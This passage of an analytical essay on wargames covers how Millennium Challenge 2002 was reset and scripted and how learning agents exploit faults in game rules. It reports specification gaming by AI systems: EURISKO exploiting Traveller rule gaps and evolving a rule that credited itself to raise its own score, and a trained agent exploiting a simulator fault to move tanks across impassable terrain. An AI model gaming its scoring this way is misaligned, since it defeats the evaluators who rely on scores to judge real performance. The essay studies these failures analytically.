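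He also complained that the software failed to model a Red system for protecting its air-defence missiles, which made them easier to destroy. The Navy's simulation barely accounted for ammunition. In one case, according to Gallup and colleagues, ships used Harpoon anti-ship missiles to destroy motor whaleboats. A real captain would hesitate to use such an expensive weapon on a small boat, especially because he might soon need it against a warship.

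These faults affected different parts of the fighting, so they don't cancel out. For example, extra missiles for defending against ballistic attack would not have saved a ship from a cruise missile.

### The recount

The naval officer whose judgment appears in Van Riper's table had 30 years' experience of surface warfare. He had commanded a group that trained sailors in damage control and firefighting, so he was well qualified to judge what a given number of hits would do to a ship. After the fault with air-launched missiles was discovered, he rechecked the results and removed every hit by such a missile, which took only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off the list of losses.

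Removing all the hits favoured Blue, because a working defence would have stopped only some of the missiles. Even so, the total fell by only one, from 19 to 18 or from 16 to 15, depending on which original figure is correct. This fault on its own therefore explains very little of the defeat. The recount comes from Van Riper's report, and he had a stake in the result, but the method was simple and made a large concession to Blue.

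The recount did not move the ships back over the horizon, switch on their self-defence systems or change the surface-launched missiles. With the fault repaired, Blue would have had to divide its defences between air-launched and surface-launched missiles, so more of the surface-launched ones might have got through.

Correcting one fault at a time has a subtler problem. Suppose a ship sinks after two hits, and in the exercise two air-launched and three surface-launched missiles hit it. Suppose also that working self-defence systems would have stopped two of the surface-launched missiles but, because of the other fault, none of the air-launched ones.

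| Fault corrected | Air-launched hits | Surface-launched hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 3 | Sinks |
| Air-launched missiles only | 0 | 3 | Sinks |
| Self-defence systems only | 2 | 1 | Sinks |
| Both | 0 | 1 | Survives |

Each correction alone seems to make no difference, but the two together save the ship. The recount corresponds to the second row. It shows that the air-launched missiles were not enough to explain the losses, but not how many ships would have survived with everything corrected.

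The obvious way to test the result was to fight the battle again several times, with the ships further out and their defences working. Kernan said he would prefer to run experiments on concepts like this in simulation, where they would not waste the troops' time. But the result rests on a single run of a faulty model, because live forces were waiting and, according to Gallup and colleagues, the Navy had no opportunity to repeat events under different conditions.

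Even a model without these faults would have had limits. An appendix to the Navy's reconstruction warns that nobody can use a simulation to discover something that was programmed into it. If the designers enter a 30% chance that a missile gets past a ship's defences, about 30% will get past over repeated runs, whether or not the real missile would do as well. The appendix argues that a simulation can test how well people use the information it gives them. By that standard, the number of ships sunk could not be strong evidence about Aegis, but the exercise could still show how Blue's staff dealt with signs of a coming attack.

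### Did Red exploit the rules?

Much of Red's plan did not depend on any fault in the software. Real armies can use couriers and signal lamps, hide missile launchers on merchant ships, and strike before an ultimatum runs out.

The position of the ships is the hardest part to judge. Van Riper had planned a coordinated attack before the ships appeared off his coast. His report quotes an intelligence assessment from the weeks before the exercise, which noted that Red's aircraft were practising over water and judged that they were training to hit an important American ship with air-launched and surface-launched missiles at almost the same moment. Red certainly benefited from the error in the ships' position, and Kernan's account makes it sound as if Red exploited it. But a commander who has prepared such an attack will naturally go ahead when he finds the enemy close to shore, whether or not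 he knows that a shipping lane in California put them there.

There is also no sign that Van Riper knew about the disabled defences. According to his report, his computer had no connection to the control cell or to Blue's data, and filters removed Blue's true positions from the displays he used. This is his own account, but Kernan partly supported it when he told reporters that Van Riper had not wanted extra information and so did not know about some of the practical limits on the exercise.

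At the same briefing, Kernan said, "He knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things." Kernan was answering a question about chemical weapons. Transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so Red could have wrecked the landing by contaminating the area at the right moment, and the control cell forbade it. If the remark is accurate, it is a reasonable complaint about exploiting the schedule. People sometimes take it to mean that Van Riper used the exercise timetable to ambush the fleet, but it concerns the landing. Red could time the attack on the ships from the date and hour in Blue's own ultimatum.

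Red most likely made a legitimate attack and got an inflated score. With the fleet further out and its defences on, the same plan would probably have sunk fewer ships, though it might still have sunk several, since surprise and numbers would have helped Red in a corrected model too. Nobody can say whether the carrier would have survived. "Nineteen ships in ten minutes" is therefore a poor forecast of a real battle in the Gulf, but that does not mean Van Riper cheated or that his plan was a trick.

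Blue's failure to expect the attack is easier to assess, because it happened before Red fired any missiles. Operational net assessment, Blue's method of studying its enemy, should have warned the staff. Cash admitted that it had "obviously" failed, and that the controllers knew it was failing before Red struck. They could see both sides' moves, so they saw the attack coming and wondered why Blue's staff could not.

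Cash added that Bell had sensed the danger. Bell and the other commanders talked almost constantly over a shared network, and their instincts did not match what the staff was telling them. Bell may have sensed the danger, but the fleet was still lost. He later said that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and called the attack a disaster from which everyone had learned.

The concept may not deserve all the blame. Bell's staff had come to it late, and Cash acknowledged that the command had required them to use the new tools without changing how they planned. Either problem could explain why they missed the warning signs. The shipping lanes and the disabled defences could not explain it, because they affected what happened to the ships. By then a rehearsal had already taken place, and the staff had had a day to ask what it was for.

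## Millennium Challenge 2002: the reset and the scripted ending

Soon after Red's attack on 27 July, Gary Luck, the retired Army general who led the control cell, telephoned Kernan. "Sir, Van Riper just slimed all of the ships," he said, according to Zenko. Kernan told the control cell to refloat them. Over the next two weeks the controllers also exposed Red's air defences, took over its chemical weapons and arranged some of its surrenders.

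Refloating the ships was a reasonable way to rescue an expensive event with thousands of troops waiting to take part. The scripting that followed is much harder to defend, because it left Blue without an independent enemy to test the command's concepts against. Popular accounts usually treat the two decisions as a single act of rigging.

### Four ships

The control cell ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The table in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* lists many of the other ships that Red hit as "fully operational" after the ruling, and at least one as damaged and limited to 15 knots.

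Two explanations for the figure survive. Jones writes that an adjudicator decided the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Van Riper, in his report, calls the figure "re-engineered" and says the controllers based it on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. He puts the second phrase in quotation marks but doesn't say whose words they were.

The two explanations would normally leave Blue with different numbers of ships. Suppose Red sinks 12 of Blue's 20 ships, a corrected model shows that it should have sunk seven, and the landing needs 16. Correcting the fault leaves Blue with 13 ships, too few to land. Restarting so that the landing can go ahead gives Blue 16, and the record then shows four losses, a number based on what the landing needs and not on an estimate from the fighting.

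If Van Riper is right about how the controllers reached their figure, they restarted the game but recorded the restart as a battle result. They could have written that Red had destroyed most of the fleet and that they had then restored the ships. Kernan was more open in public, answering "True, it was" when a reporter said at the September briefing that the Blue fleet had been sunk. According to Jones, the command's final report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

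Kernan refloated the ships because real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego to carry out the required landing by force. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) similarly explains that the game would otherwise have stopped immediately.

Van Riper complained that the control cell's rulings continued to differ from the model's results for the rest of the exercise, including for air and land forces. If he was right, refloating the ships was the first of many times the control cell changed the losses.

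### Rules for the night

From the start, Red could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. local time except in response to a Blue action. The control cell explained that Blue didn't have enough staff and simulation operators to work around the clock. This was a real problem, but the rule made Blue safe from surprise for half of every day, and Red's strategy depended on surprise.

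The controllers then rewrote the rule twice in less than eleven hours. Under the 28 July version, Red's ships had to stay where they were at night. They could fire on Blue ships they detected moving, though the controllers wrote that this was "not supposed to happen since BLUE is not going to move". The version sent early the next morning let both sides move, but Red's ships could not follow Blue's or move within range of resting ones. On land, only Blue could start a fight.

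Zenko describes the night rules as the same for both sides, but that doesn't match the text of the second revision. In its final report, which he quotes, the command conceded that the changes had caused some confusion and "potentially provided the blue team operational advantages".

### Orders to Red's staff

On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions on Red's operations to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The stated reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for a landing by force, meaning it had not yet weakened Red's defences enough. The live forces could not wait for Blue to do so.

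Van Riper's report reproduces some of the messages. One sent that afternoon specified which of Red's remaining air-defence batteries and coastal missiles were to "illuminate", or switch on their radars, which would give away their positions. In the first, 13-hour phase, they would transmit and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". The controllers would turn off any that survived over the next two hours. The message's writer worried that exposing the coastal missiles as well might be "overkill".

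A second message that evening said the controllers were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the ratio of Blue's troops to Red's. It added that they would probably have to turn off a battery still active near the paratroopers' route. Turning it off would give Blue's aircraft a clear path whether or not Blue's attacks on the air defences worked.

Van Riper's team had also prepared to shoot down the V-22 Ospreys carrying the first wave of Marines. These tilt-rotor aircraft show up clearly on radar. According to Zenko, the control cell forbade Red to fire on the Ospreys, Blue's C-130 transports or the live parachute drop. When Van Riper complained to Kernan, Kernan told him that he was playing out of character and that a real opponent would never have done what he did.

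Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and, six days into the exercise, stepped down as Red's commander. He stayed as an adviser for the remaining 17 days and so was there to record the scripting that followed, although some retellings imply that he walked out.

The orders to the air-defence batteries make one of the Air Force's claims hard to assess. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led Blue's air and space forces, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealthy F/A-22 fighters and B-2 bombers had managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. The claim may be partly true, because the message of 29 July lists two types of Red missile system as already destroyed. But nobody can separate what stealth achieved after that date from what Blue gained because Red's crews had to reveal their positions.

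### Three reasons to refuse chemical weapons

On 29 July Van Riper also announced that Red would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow this because it did not fit the character the designers had created for Red's general. Van Riper objected that this character was plainly willing to use chemical weapons against an invasion.

When Red's acting commander asked again on 1 August, the control cell gave a different reason, saying that the exercise was classified as secret and Blue's response would have involved information classified at a higher level. Two days later Red learned that Blue's senior mentor, the retired officer advising Blue's commander, was taking over decisions about where Red's chemical weapons were. At the September briefing, Kernan gave a third reason, the 36-hour limit on the transport aircraft, and Cash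 again brought up the general's character.

Kernan's explanation is the strongest. With persistent chemicals on the landing area, a real force would have waited or gone somewhere else, but neither was possible in the exercise. That justifies protecting the landing area until the aircraft had left, but not a ban for the whole exercise. Controllers who keep changing their explanation may be protecting a conclusion, although in an exercise this complicated all of these reasons could have been genuine. Letting Blue's mentor decide where Red kept its weapons is harder to excuse, since finding them was part of Blue's task.

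### Surrenders and a planned death

By 5 August Blue had to retake the four disputed islands, but its planners could not assemble enough troops to attack all of them with favourable odds. The control cell told Red to script a surrender on two islands so that Blue would have to attack only the other two.

Suppose Red has one battalion on each of four islands and Blue wants three battalions for every defending one. Blue needs 12 battalions but has six. If two islands surrender, six are enough and the plan works on paper, but nobody has found out why Blue was six battalions short.

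Van Riper offered three possible reasons. The designers might have made Red too strong from the start, the net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation might have left Red with more troops than should have survived. The first would have required changing the scenario, the second would have been evidence against a concept the exercise was supposed to test, and the third would have required fixing the software. The surrender let play continue without anyone having to decide which reason was right.

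The controllers also scripted the death of Red's general. On 1 August, once it was clear that Blue was hunting him, Red's staff began entering his position in the simulation, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day, until a Blue special operations raid killed him on 9 August, as planned.

An earlier plan to raid a terrorist group called Black Star casts doubt on some of the evidence for the net assessment. At a review on 1 August, Bell presented the plan as a sign that the method worked. According to Van Riper, Blue's staff had received the information it needed directly from special operations officers in the control cell, and this information was later added to the net assessment's database so that the database would match the plan. In September, Cash told reporters that the net assessment had helped persuade Bell to go after particular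 individuals with a small force instead of a much larger conventional one. If Cash was describing the Black Star plan, as seems likely, his best example of the method's success depended on information that the method had not produced.

Some interventions made the exercise harder for Blue. Kernan said that the controllers forced Bell into a hurried and risky raid on a weapons site to test whether his staff could gather intelligence, make decisions and pass on orders quickly enough, which mattered more than whether he won. This was a legitimate use of scripting, because the controllers fixed the situation and let Blue's officers decide how to respond.

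Another ruling hid a mistake by Blue. On 5 August Bell chose to bomb the last store of chemical warheads to avoid losing more of his troops. The control cell ruled that the bombs had destroyed everything and caused no casualties. Yet Kernan and Cash later described a strike, apparently the same one, that would have spread the contents of a store and harmed many civilians. Cash said that the net assessment should have warned Blue and that the controllers should never have allowed the strike. The command therefore seems to have learned the right lesson, even though the control cell had ruled the strike a success.

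### Van Riper's ratings

Van Riper dated his report 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. He gave six copies to senior leaders at the command and, he told Zenko, never heard back from them. He also emailed several colleagues because he feared that a press release would use his name to support a concept he thought had failed, as he believed one had after Unified Vision. Someone passed the email to the Army Times. In the email, as quoted by Slate, Van Riper called the exercise "almost entirely scripted to ensure a Blue 'win'".

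The report is more measured than the email. Van Riper went through the restrictions and other problems one by one and judged how much most of them would affect an assessment of the concepts.

| Restriction | Date | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attacks on Blue's deployment | Before the start | Moderate |
| Forbidding major Red attacks at night | From the start | Significant |
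| Changing the night rules | 28–29 July | Minimal |
| Sending orders directly to Red's staff | From 29 July | Very significant |
| Refusing chemical weapons | From 29 July | Significant |
| Scripting surrenders on two islands | 5 August | Moderate by itself |
| Scripting the general's location and death | 5–9 August | Very significant |
| All the scripting together | From 29 July | Very significant |

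Van Riper called these ratings subjective, and he had an obvious interest in showing the exercise was unfair. But he didn't give everything a high score; he thought the changes to the night rules would hardly matter, although the command mentioned them in its own report. His main objection was that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy.

He made a similar distinction in a television interview, which ShadowSpear's *Is The U.S. Vulnerable In The Persian Gulf*, a post on a military web forum, reproduces. He said that the exercise was not rigged and had started as free play, but that the command began scripting it on about the third or fourth day, when its concepts fell short of expectations. The messages to Red's staff support his account of when control tightened, to within a couple of days, but not his account of the motive. The messages he reproduces mention the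 live event and the need to set conditions for it, but none mentions proving a concept.

### The official defence

General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the simplest argument for refloating the ships. If an enemy kills you on the first day, he said, you can do nothing for the next 13 days, or someone can bring you back to life and get 13 more days of experiment out of you. He understated his case, because 19 days remained after the attack. Zenko told Jones that about a fifth of the participating forces were in live exercises, which could not have gone ahead realistically without the carrier group.

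Pace's argument justifies the restart but not the scripting, because extra days are useful as an experiment only if something can still go wrong. Once the controllers had decided how the fighting would end, the remaining days could be used to train people and test equipment, but not to find out whether the concepts would defeat an enemy.

The shortage of aircraft and live troops explains more. It is a good reason to stop Red from delaying the landing, and perhaps to order Red's air defences removed when Blue had failed to clear them in time. Still, the controllers could have let the real paratroopers jump while the simulation calculated how many aircraft Red would have shot down. That might have been impractical at two days' notice, because the designers had deliberately tied the live and simulated forces together. But a 36-hour window cannot explain interventions that continued from 29 July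 to 9 August, and the reason Van Riper records for the island surrenders did not involve aircraft.

Kernan also argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. In an exercise, he said, forces practise existing doctrine with existing equipment, and their commanders measure them against known standards. An experiment tests a hypothesis about the future. In his account, the enemy in an experiment can think freely but cannot always act freely, because the organisers have to cover certain things in a limited time. *Millennium Challenge Part Of 'Transformation Journey,' General Says* (Gilmore, 2002), an official news story about the briefing, quotes him as summing this up with "sometimes you interfere a little bit".

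The distinction is real, but it doesn't help Kernan much. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, gives the hypothesis that American forces could carry out rapid decisive operations in 2007 against "a determined 2007 enemy" if an improved joint headquarters used the net assessment and effects-based operations. (Effects-based operations combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure to change what an enemy does.) The enemy's determination was therefore part of what the command said it was testing. Most of the pressure to interfere came from the live forces and their timetable, which by Kernan's definition belong to an exercise.

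Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, replied that Red had been free in some parts and constrained in others so that the experiment and the live events could go ahead. That account is accurate but incomplete. He also denied that "the books were cooked", and Pace said he absolutely believed that nobody had rigged the exercise.

Cash, who had commanded the Army's National Training Center, gave a more elaborate defence. At the center, soldiers in the opposing force can act freely, but their commander has to create set conditions for the unit in training. Cash also distinguished an opposing force, which fights the players, from a red team, which attacks an idea from the day someone writes it down. He thought Van Riper's report confused the two.

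The comparison with the training center is poor, because units go there to practise, not to test new concepts. The point about red teams is better, because if other people had already attacked the concepts thoroughly, less would have depended on Van Riper's freedom of action. Myers counts 23 workshops and 16 smaller experiments before the main event. However, War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* claims that independent analysts had recommended scrapping three concepts after smaller tests, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own. If that is true, the earlier work should have made the command more cautious.

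U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by calling the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But Zenko quotes a passage from the same report saying that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". According to the passage, the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory" and set up the next part of the exercise, the transition after the fighting. This admission is much stronger evidence than Van Riper's complaint because it went against the command's own interest. It establishes that scripting took place, but not whether anyone intended to deceive.

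### What the results could still support

Scripting an outcome removes its value as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept works, and that in free play Blue would win 80% of the time if it works and 40% if it doesn't. A Blue victory in free play then raises the observer's estimate to 67%. If the controllers will make Blue win either way, the estimate should stay at 50%.

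According to Zenko, the final report attributes any Blue victory mainly to larger and better forces. Blue might have won with ordinary methods, but no second Blue team fought the same campaign without the new concepts for comparison.

This doesn't make all the results worthless, because some of the concepts concerned how Blue's headquarters worked and depended little on what Red did.

| Concept | Best evidence | What the exercise could support |
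|---|---|---|
| Standing joint headquarters | A new staff started work within days | It probably saves time in setting up |
| Shared information system | Commanders and planners stayed in contact | It works on common equipment |
| Interagency coordination group | Civilian agencies took part | Very little |
| Operational net assessment | Staff missed Red's attack | It was not ready |
| Effects-based operations | Some non-military pressure on Red | It was not ready |
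| Rapid decisive operations | A scripted Blue victory | No claim that it would win |

The standing headquarters was a permanent group of about 55 specialists who would form the core of a wartime staff. Some of the evidence for it came about by accident. When III Corps had to take over at short notice, the command sent it these specialists, and Kernan said they did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. What later happened to Red doesn't affect that observation, but it is a single case without a comparison group, and the headquarters missed an attack even though it had formed quickly.

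The shared information system has similar support. Bell directed the landing operations while flying across the country in a C-17 transport aircraft, in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. He lost contact for only about 15 minutes, while moving to a command ship. The equipment for the aircraft cost only about $500,000. But the command had given every participant the same hardware and software, so it avoided the difficult job of connecting the services' existing systems. Cash also noticed lower-ranking officers making decisions that generals would once have made, and said he didn't know whether this was good.

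The interagency group was supposed to coordinate the military with civilian departments, but it had little diplomacy to coordinate. Van Riper reports that the control cell restrained Red's political strategy for the first two days because the civilian officials on Blue's side had other duties. Blue then rejected every Red offer to negotiate. Kernan nevertheless wanted every regional command to have such a group. The exercise offered little evidence for this, though he may have been right.

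The failure of the net assessment is one of the better-supported findings, since Blue's staff missed the coming attack while Red was still largely free to act. Later evidence also supports it, as Van Riper writes that on 30 July Blue apparently still didn't know it had destroyed all of Red's SA-20 long-range air-defence missiles. Kernan considered the idea of net assessment sound but said the tools to support it did not yet exist.

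Effects-based operations did no better. Blue was supposed to influence Red's leaders and population as well as attack them, but Van Riper's team saw almost no messages meant to influence them. After the exercise, controllers told him Blue had carried out many of these operations but, for some reason, the material had never reached Red. Nobody could tell, then, whether it would have changed anyone's mind. Cash said Blue had also targeted the general's wealthy supporters and his oil revenue, but Van Riper saw evidence only of military force. Kernan still believed the approach would become the nation's way of fighting, "but it ain't ready yet".

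Kernan's decision to hold back these two concepts is evidence in his favour, because a command determined to approve everything would not have done so. According to Zenko, officials responding to the leaked email had insisted that all 11 major concepts were validated, and AFCEA's magazine also reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts. By 17 September Kernan was putting forward only two of the four main concepts. But the hypothesis depended on both of the concepts he held back, so the exercise could not have confirmed it without them.

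There was little other support for rapid decisive operations. When a reporter asked whether Blue had ever made decisions faster than Red, Cash said yes, but only weakly. Van Riper counted 23 days from the arrival of Blue's first deterrent forces to the start of its offensive, and Red still held its southern mainland at the end. Myers conceded that American forces could not yet conduct such operations on the desired scale, though he expected them to do so within the decade if the Pentagon followed the command's recommendations.

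These judgments mattered outside the command. Before the exercise, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a story from DVIDS, the US military's media service, said that the Defense Department and Congress would use the data to judge the force's effectiveness. Jones reports that after the exercise, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan which of its lessons the military should apply to Iraq.

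Van Riper concluded that the command could present Millennium Challenge only as training that had perhaps improved some procedures. That is slightly too harsh, because the failure to foresee the attack was a real finding about the net assessment. The exercise was also valuable training for Bell, the commander who lost. Bell told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do, and estimated that he himself had set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

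## When the player is a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that improves its play by trial and error against a score. It can fight the same battle thousands of times before a tournament or exercise begins, whereas Van Riper had one chance to attack the Blue fleet. EURISKO, an early learning agent, helped its author win an American wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely by finding gaps in the rules. The organisers rewrote the rules after the first win and, by his account, asked him to stay away after the second.

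Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written EURISKO to make discoveries in several fields, including mathematics and chip design. The tournament game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, and the fleets then fight in pairs. The rules ran to more than 100 pages, as Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983). A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and the player had to choose about 50 values for each one, such as its armour, speed and weapons. The choice of fleet decided most battles because the tactics were trivial. There were far too many possible fleets to check one by one.

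### A fleet of armoured rocks

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, including each weapon and each type of damage. He also supplied a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast and carrying one enormous gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and concluded that about 20 large ships made the best fleet. Most human entrants built similar fleets.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and listed the differences between the winner and the loser. It then proposed several rules that could explain the result, such as "more armour is better", and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others, and had them fight. The alterations were random at first, but the surviving rules increasingly guided them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of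 its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a total of about 10,000 battles. This is consistent with Lenat's figure of 1,300 hours of computing, which works out to just under eight minutes a battle.

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships. According to the listing in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), 75 of them were identical slow ships built inside hollow asteroids, which made cheap hulls. These ships had heavy armour and many small missile weapons.

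In its simulations, EURISKO had found that enough armour made a ship immune to energy weapons, which most opponents carried in large numbers. Each large enemy ship then had little left to use except its big gun, and one shot could sink only one ship, however cheap. Even if 20 of these guns never missed, they would need five rounds to sink 96 ships. In a typical battle, Lenat writes, 20 enemy ships faced EURISKO's 96, and the count fell to 15 against 81 after one round, 11 against 70 after two and 1 against 46 after four.

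Other features of EURISKO's designs depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 dropped to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit killed one person and left enough crew to run the ship. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed damage.

EURISKO discovered one ship design by accident, when a simulated fleet lost everything except a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO made it a rule to include such a ship, and later designed another solely to destroy enemy lifeboats. Lenat never had to use either in battle. In the 1981 final, he explained to his opponent that if he were losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs and restart the battle, as often as necessary.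 The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

Correcting the game's rules would remove the crew trick and the endless repairs. The swarm of cheap ships is harder to dismiss, because a real navy that relies on a few expensive guns can face more targets than it can shoot at. But Lenat thought that little of what EURISKO found would apply to real naval design.

### Who designed the winning fleet?

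In his own paper, Lenat says he read EURISKO's overnight results each morning, deleted rules he considered invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, adding that neither could have won alone and that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. Popular versions of the story give the program nearly all the credit. Gladwell (2009), for example, says in The New Yorker that Lenat gave EURISKO no advice and let it work things out for itself.

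Gladwell also quotes Lenat as saying that the 1981 ships had no defence and sank at the first hit. In the 1983 paper, the 1981 ships are heavily armoured and the 1982 ships are not, so Lenat had probably mixed up the two fleets. In the same account, a hundred computers ran ten hours a night for about a month, or about 30,000 hours. The paper is the better source for both details because it was written much closer to the event.

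A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suspects that the victory is better evidence about the game than about EURISKO, because anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer might have found a winning fleet. The 1981 runner-up's fleet offers some support for this view, since it was similar but less extreme and was apparently designed without a program like EURISKO.

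Repeating the 1981 search without the morning weeding would show how much EURISKO could do alone, and this may now be possible. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the program in a public archive in 2023, after Lenat's death, and reports that another enthusiast has since run it.

### Repairing the rules

A draft of possible rule changes for 1982, dated 4 February, survives in Lenat's old computer files. Housman wrote the draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), after running some of the tournament play. It describes several of the gaps in the rules that EURISKO's fleet had used.

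| Gap in the 1981 rules | Use in EURISKO's fleet | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged ships could be repaired very quickly | Restart a losing battle behind one unhittable ship | No repairs in tournaments |
| Some small ships were impossible to hit | Guarantee at least a stalemate | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| A ship's last battery of a weapon weakened in steps | Carry a useless laser to absorb damage | One hit destroys a small battery |
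| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Rely on large numbers of missiles | 30 missiles in each triple turret |

Lenat confirms that the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. The proposal on missiles would probably have had much less effect. Housman considered missiles the game's greatest problem, partly because some battles had run for more than 400 turns without a result. But a turret with 30 missiles that fires three a turn runs out after ten turns, and EURISKO's typical battle was over in five. The draft also left the crew rule unchanged.

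Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 event, too late to run a new search from scratch. The draft in his files suggests that he had known the likely direction of the changes for five months. EURISKO could also reuse some general rules from the first year, especially one that favoured designs close to an extreme but not quite at it. The new fleet was mostly very fast ships with no armour. It won, although experienced players jeered at it as they had at the first fleet.

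Gladwell reports that the 1982 rules took the whole fleet's agility into account, so EURISKO sank its own damaged ships to keep them from slowing the fleet. The 1983 paper doesn't mention this, but the story is plausible, because Housman proposed letting players abandon damaged ships and a comment in the draft said that only ships still in the formation should count towards fleet agility. Each change looked reasonable, but together they would have created a new loophole by letting a player make a fleet more agile by abandoning damaged ships.

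The organisers handled the first win better than the control cells handled the results in the Midway and Millennium Challenge games. They let the result stand, identified specific faults and changed the rules for everyone before the next event. Lenat told Johnson, however, that after the second win the organisers asked him not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. No account from the organisers confirms this. In his own paper, apparently written before the request, Lenat wrote that he was looking forward to the 1983 event.

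Keeping a player out because he will probably win is an override, since it prevents free play from deciding the result. It did little harm here, because people enter a hobby tournament for fun and most would not enjoy losing to the same computer every July. If the organisers had been trying to produce sound rules, they would have been turning away their best tester.

### Picking the plan with the largest error

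EURISKO also produced a rule that exploited the program's own scoring. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule created something valuable. Johnson describes how the new rule's worth kept climbing although it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the most valuable concepts in the system and entered its own name as their creator. This required no intention to cheat, because the program kept whatever scored well.

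The same thing can happen whenever someone chooses the best-scoring plan from a large number:

adjudicated value = true value + error

A plan's true value is how well it would do in war, and the error is whatever the game wrongly adds or takes away. A plan can come top because it is good, because the error raises its score, or both. The more plans are compared, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its true value. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

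In the simplest case, all the plans are equally good, so their scores differ only because of error. The errors are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a staff picks the best-scoring of three plans, the expected error in that plan's score is about 0.8. The expected error rises to 1.5 with ten plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million, even though the chosen plan is no better than the rest.

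Real errors rarely behave so neatly. The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with the same standard deviation in the first three columns.

| Plans compared | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Bounded errors | Chance of finding a rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | Almost 100% |

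The second column assumes that three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to every plan. If a model makes all Blue missiles a little too accurate, for example, the scores of all missile plans rise by about the same amount, so the error has little effect on which of them scores highest. Sharing this much of the variance halves the winner's expected error. The scores can still be inaccurate, since the common part of the error can raise or lower all of them together.

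The bounded errors can be at most 1.73 in either direction, and every value in between is equally likely. Searching a thousand plans is enough to find one with an error very near the limit, so searching a million adds almost nothing.

The last column is probably closest to how software behaves. It assumes a fault that affects one plan in 10,000 but is worth so much that any plan using it wins. A player who tries ten plans will almost certainly miss the fault, but one who tries a million will almost certainly find it. A wargame can therefore give sensible results for years with human players and fail the first time someone connects a learning agent to it.

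Plans also differ in quality, so searching is worthwhile. If true values vary as much as errors do, and both follow independent normal distributions, the best-scoring plan out of 1,000 will on average be 2.3 standard deviations better than an ordinary plan. Its score will overstate its value by the same amount on average, making its advantage look twice as large as it is.

A learning agent doesn't draw its plans at random, although these figures assume it does. Many of its million attempts are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer independent plans. But an agent that finds a profitable fault will return to it and get better at exploiting it. The search can therefore reach a fault that random sampling would almost never find, if each step towards it raises the score.

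### Tanks on impassable ground

A US Army experiment gives a simple example of such a fault. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers trained agents to command Blue in a brigade attack called TigerClaw. Blue has to cross a wadi, a desert river bed passable at only a few points, and defeat the Red force. The researchers built the scenario in both a modified version of *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game, and OpSim, a military planning simulator.

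In the researchers' early experiments, an agent exploited a fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. They describe this in one sentence, without naming the simulator or saying how much the agent gained. If the terrain was the wadi, the fault would have let Blue's tanks avoid the crossing points, where a sensible defender would wait.

The researchers add that people often discover this kind of exploit only after training, when they study the agent's behaviour. The score goes up whether the agent has learned better tactics or found a way to drive tanks through an obstacle. A person watching one battle on a map would probably spot the tanks at once, but training involves thousands of battles, too many for anyone to watch.

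In the *StarCraft* version, Blue gained ten points for crossing the wadi and ten for each Red unit it destroyed. It lost ten for retreating across the wadi and ten for each of its own units that Red destroyed. Without the penalty for retreating, an agent could collect points by crossing back and forth. After 8,000 training battles, the agent scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. The comparison used 100 battles by the agent and only ten by the human.

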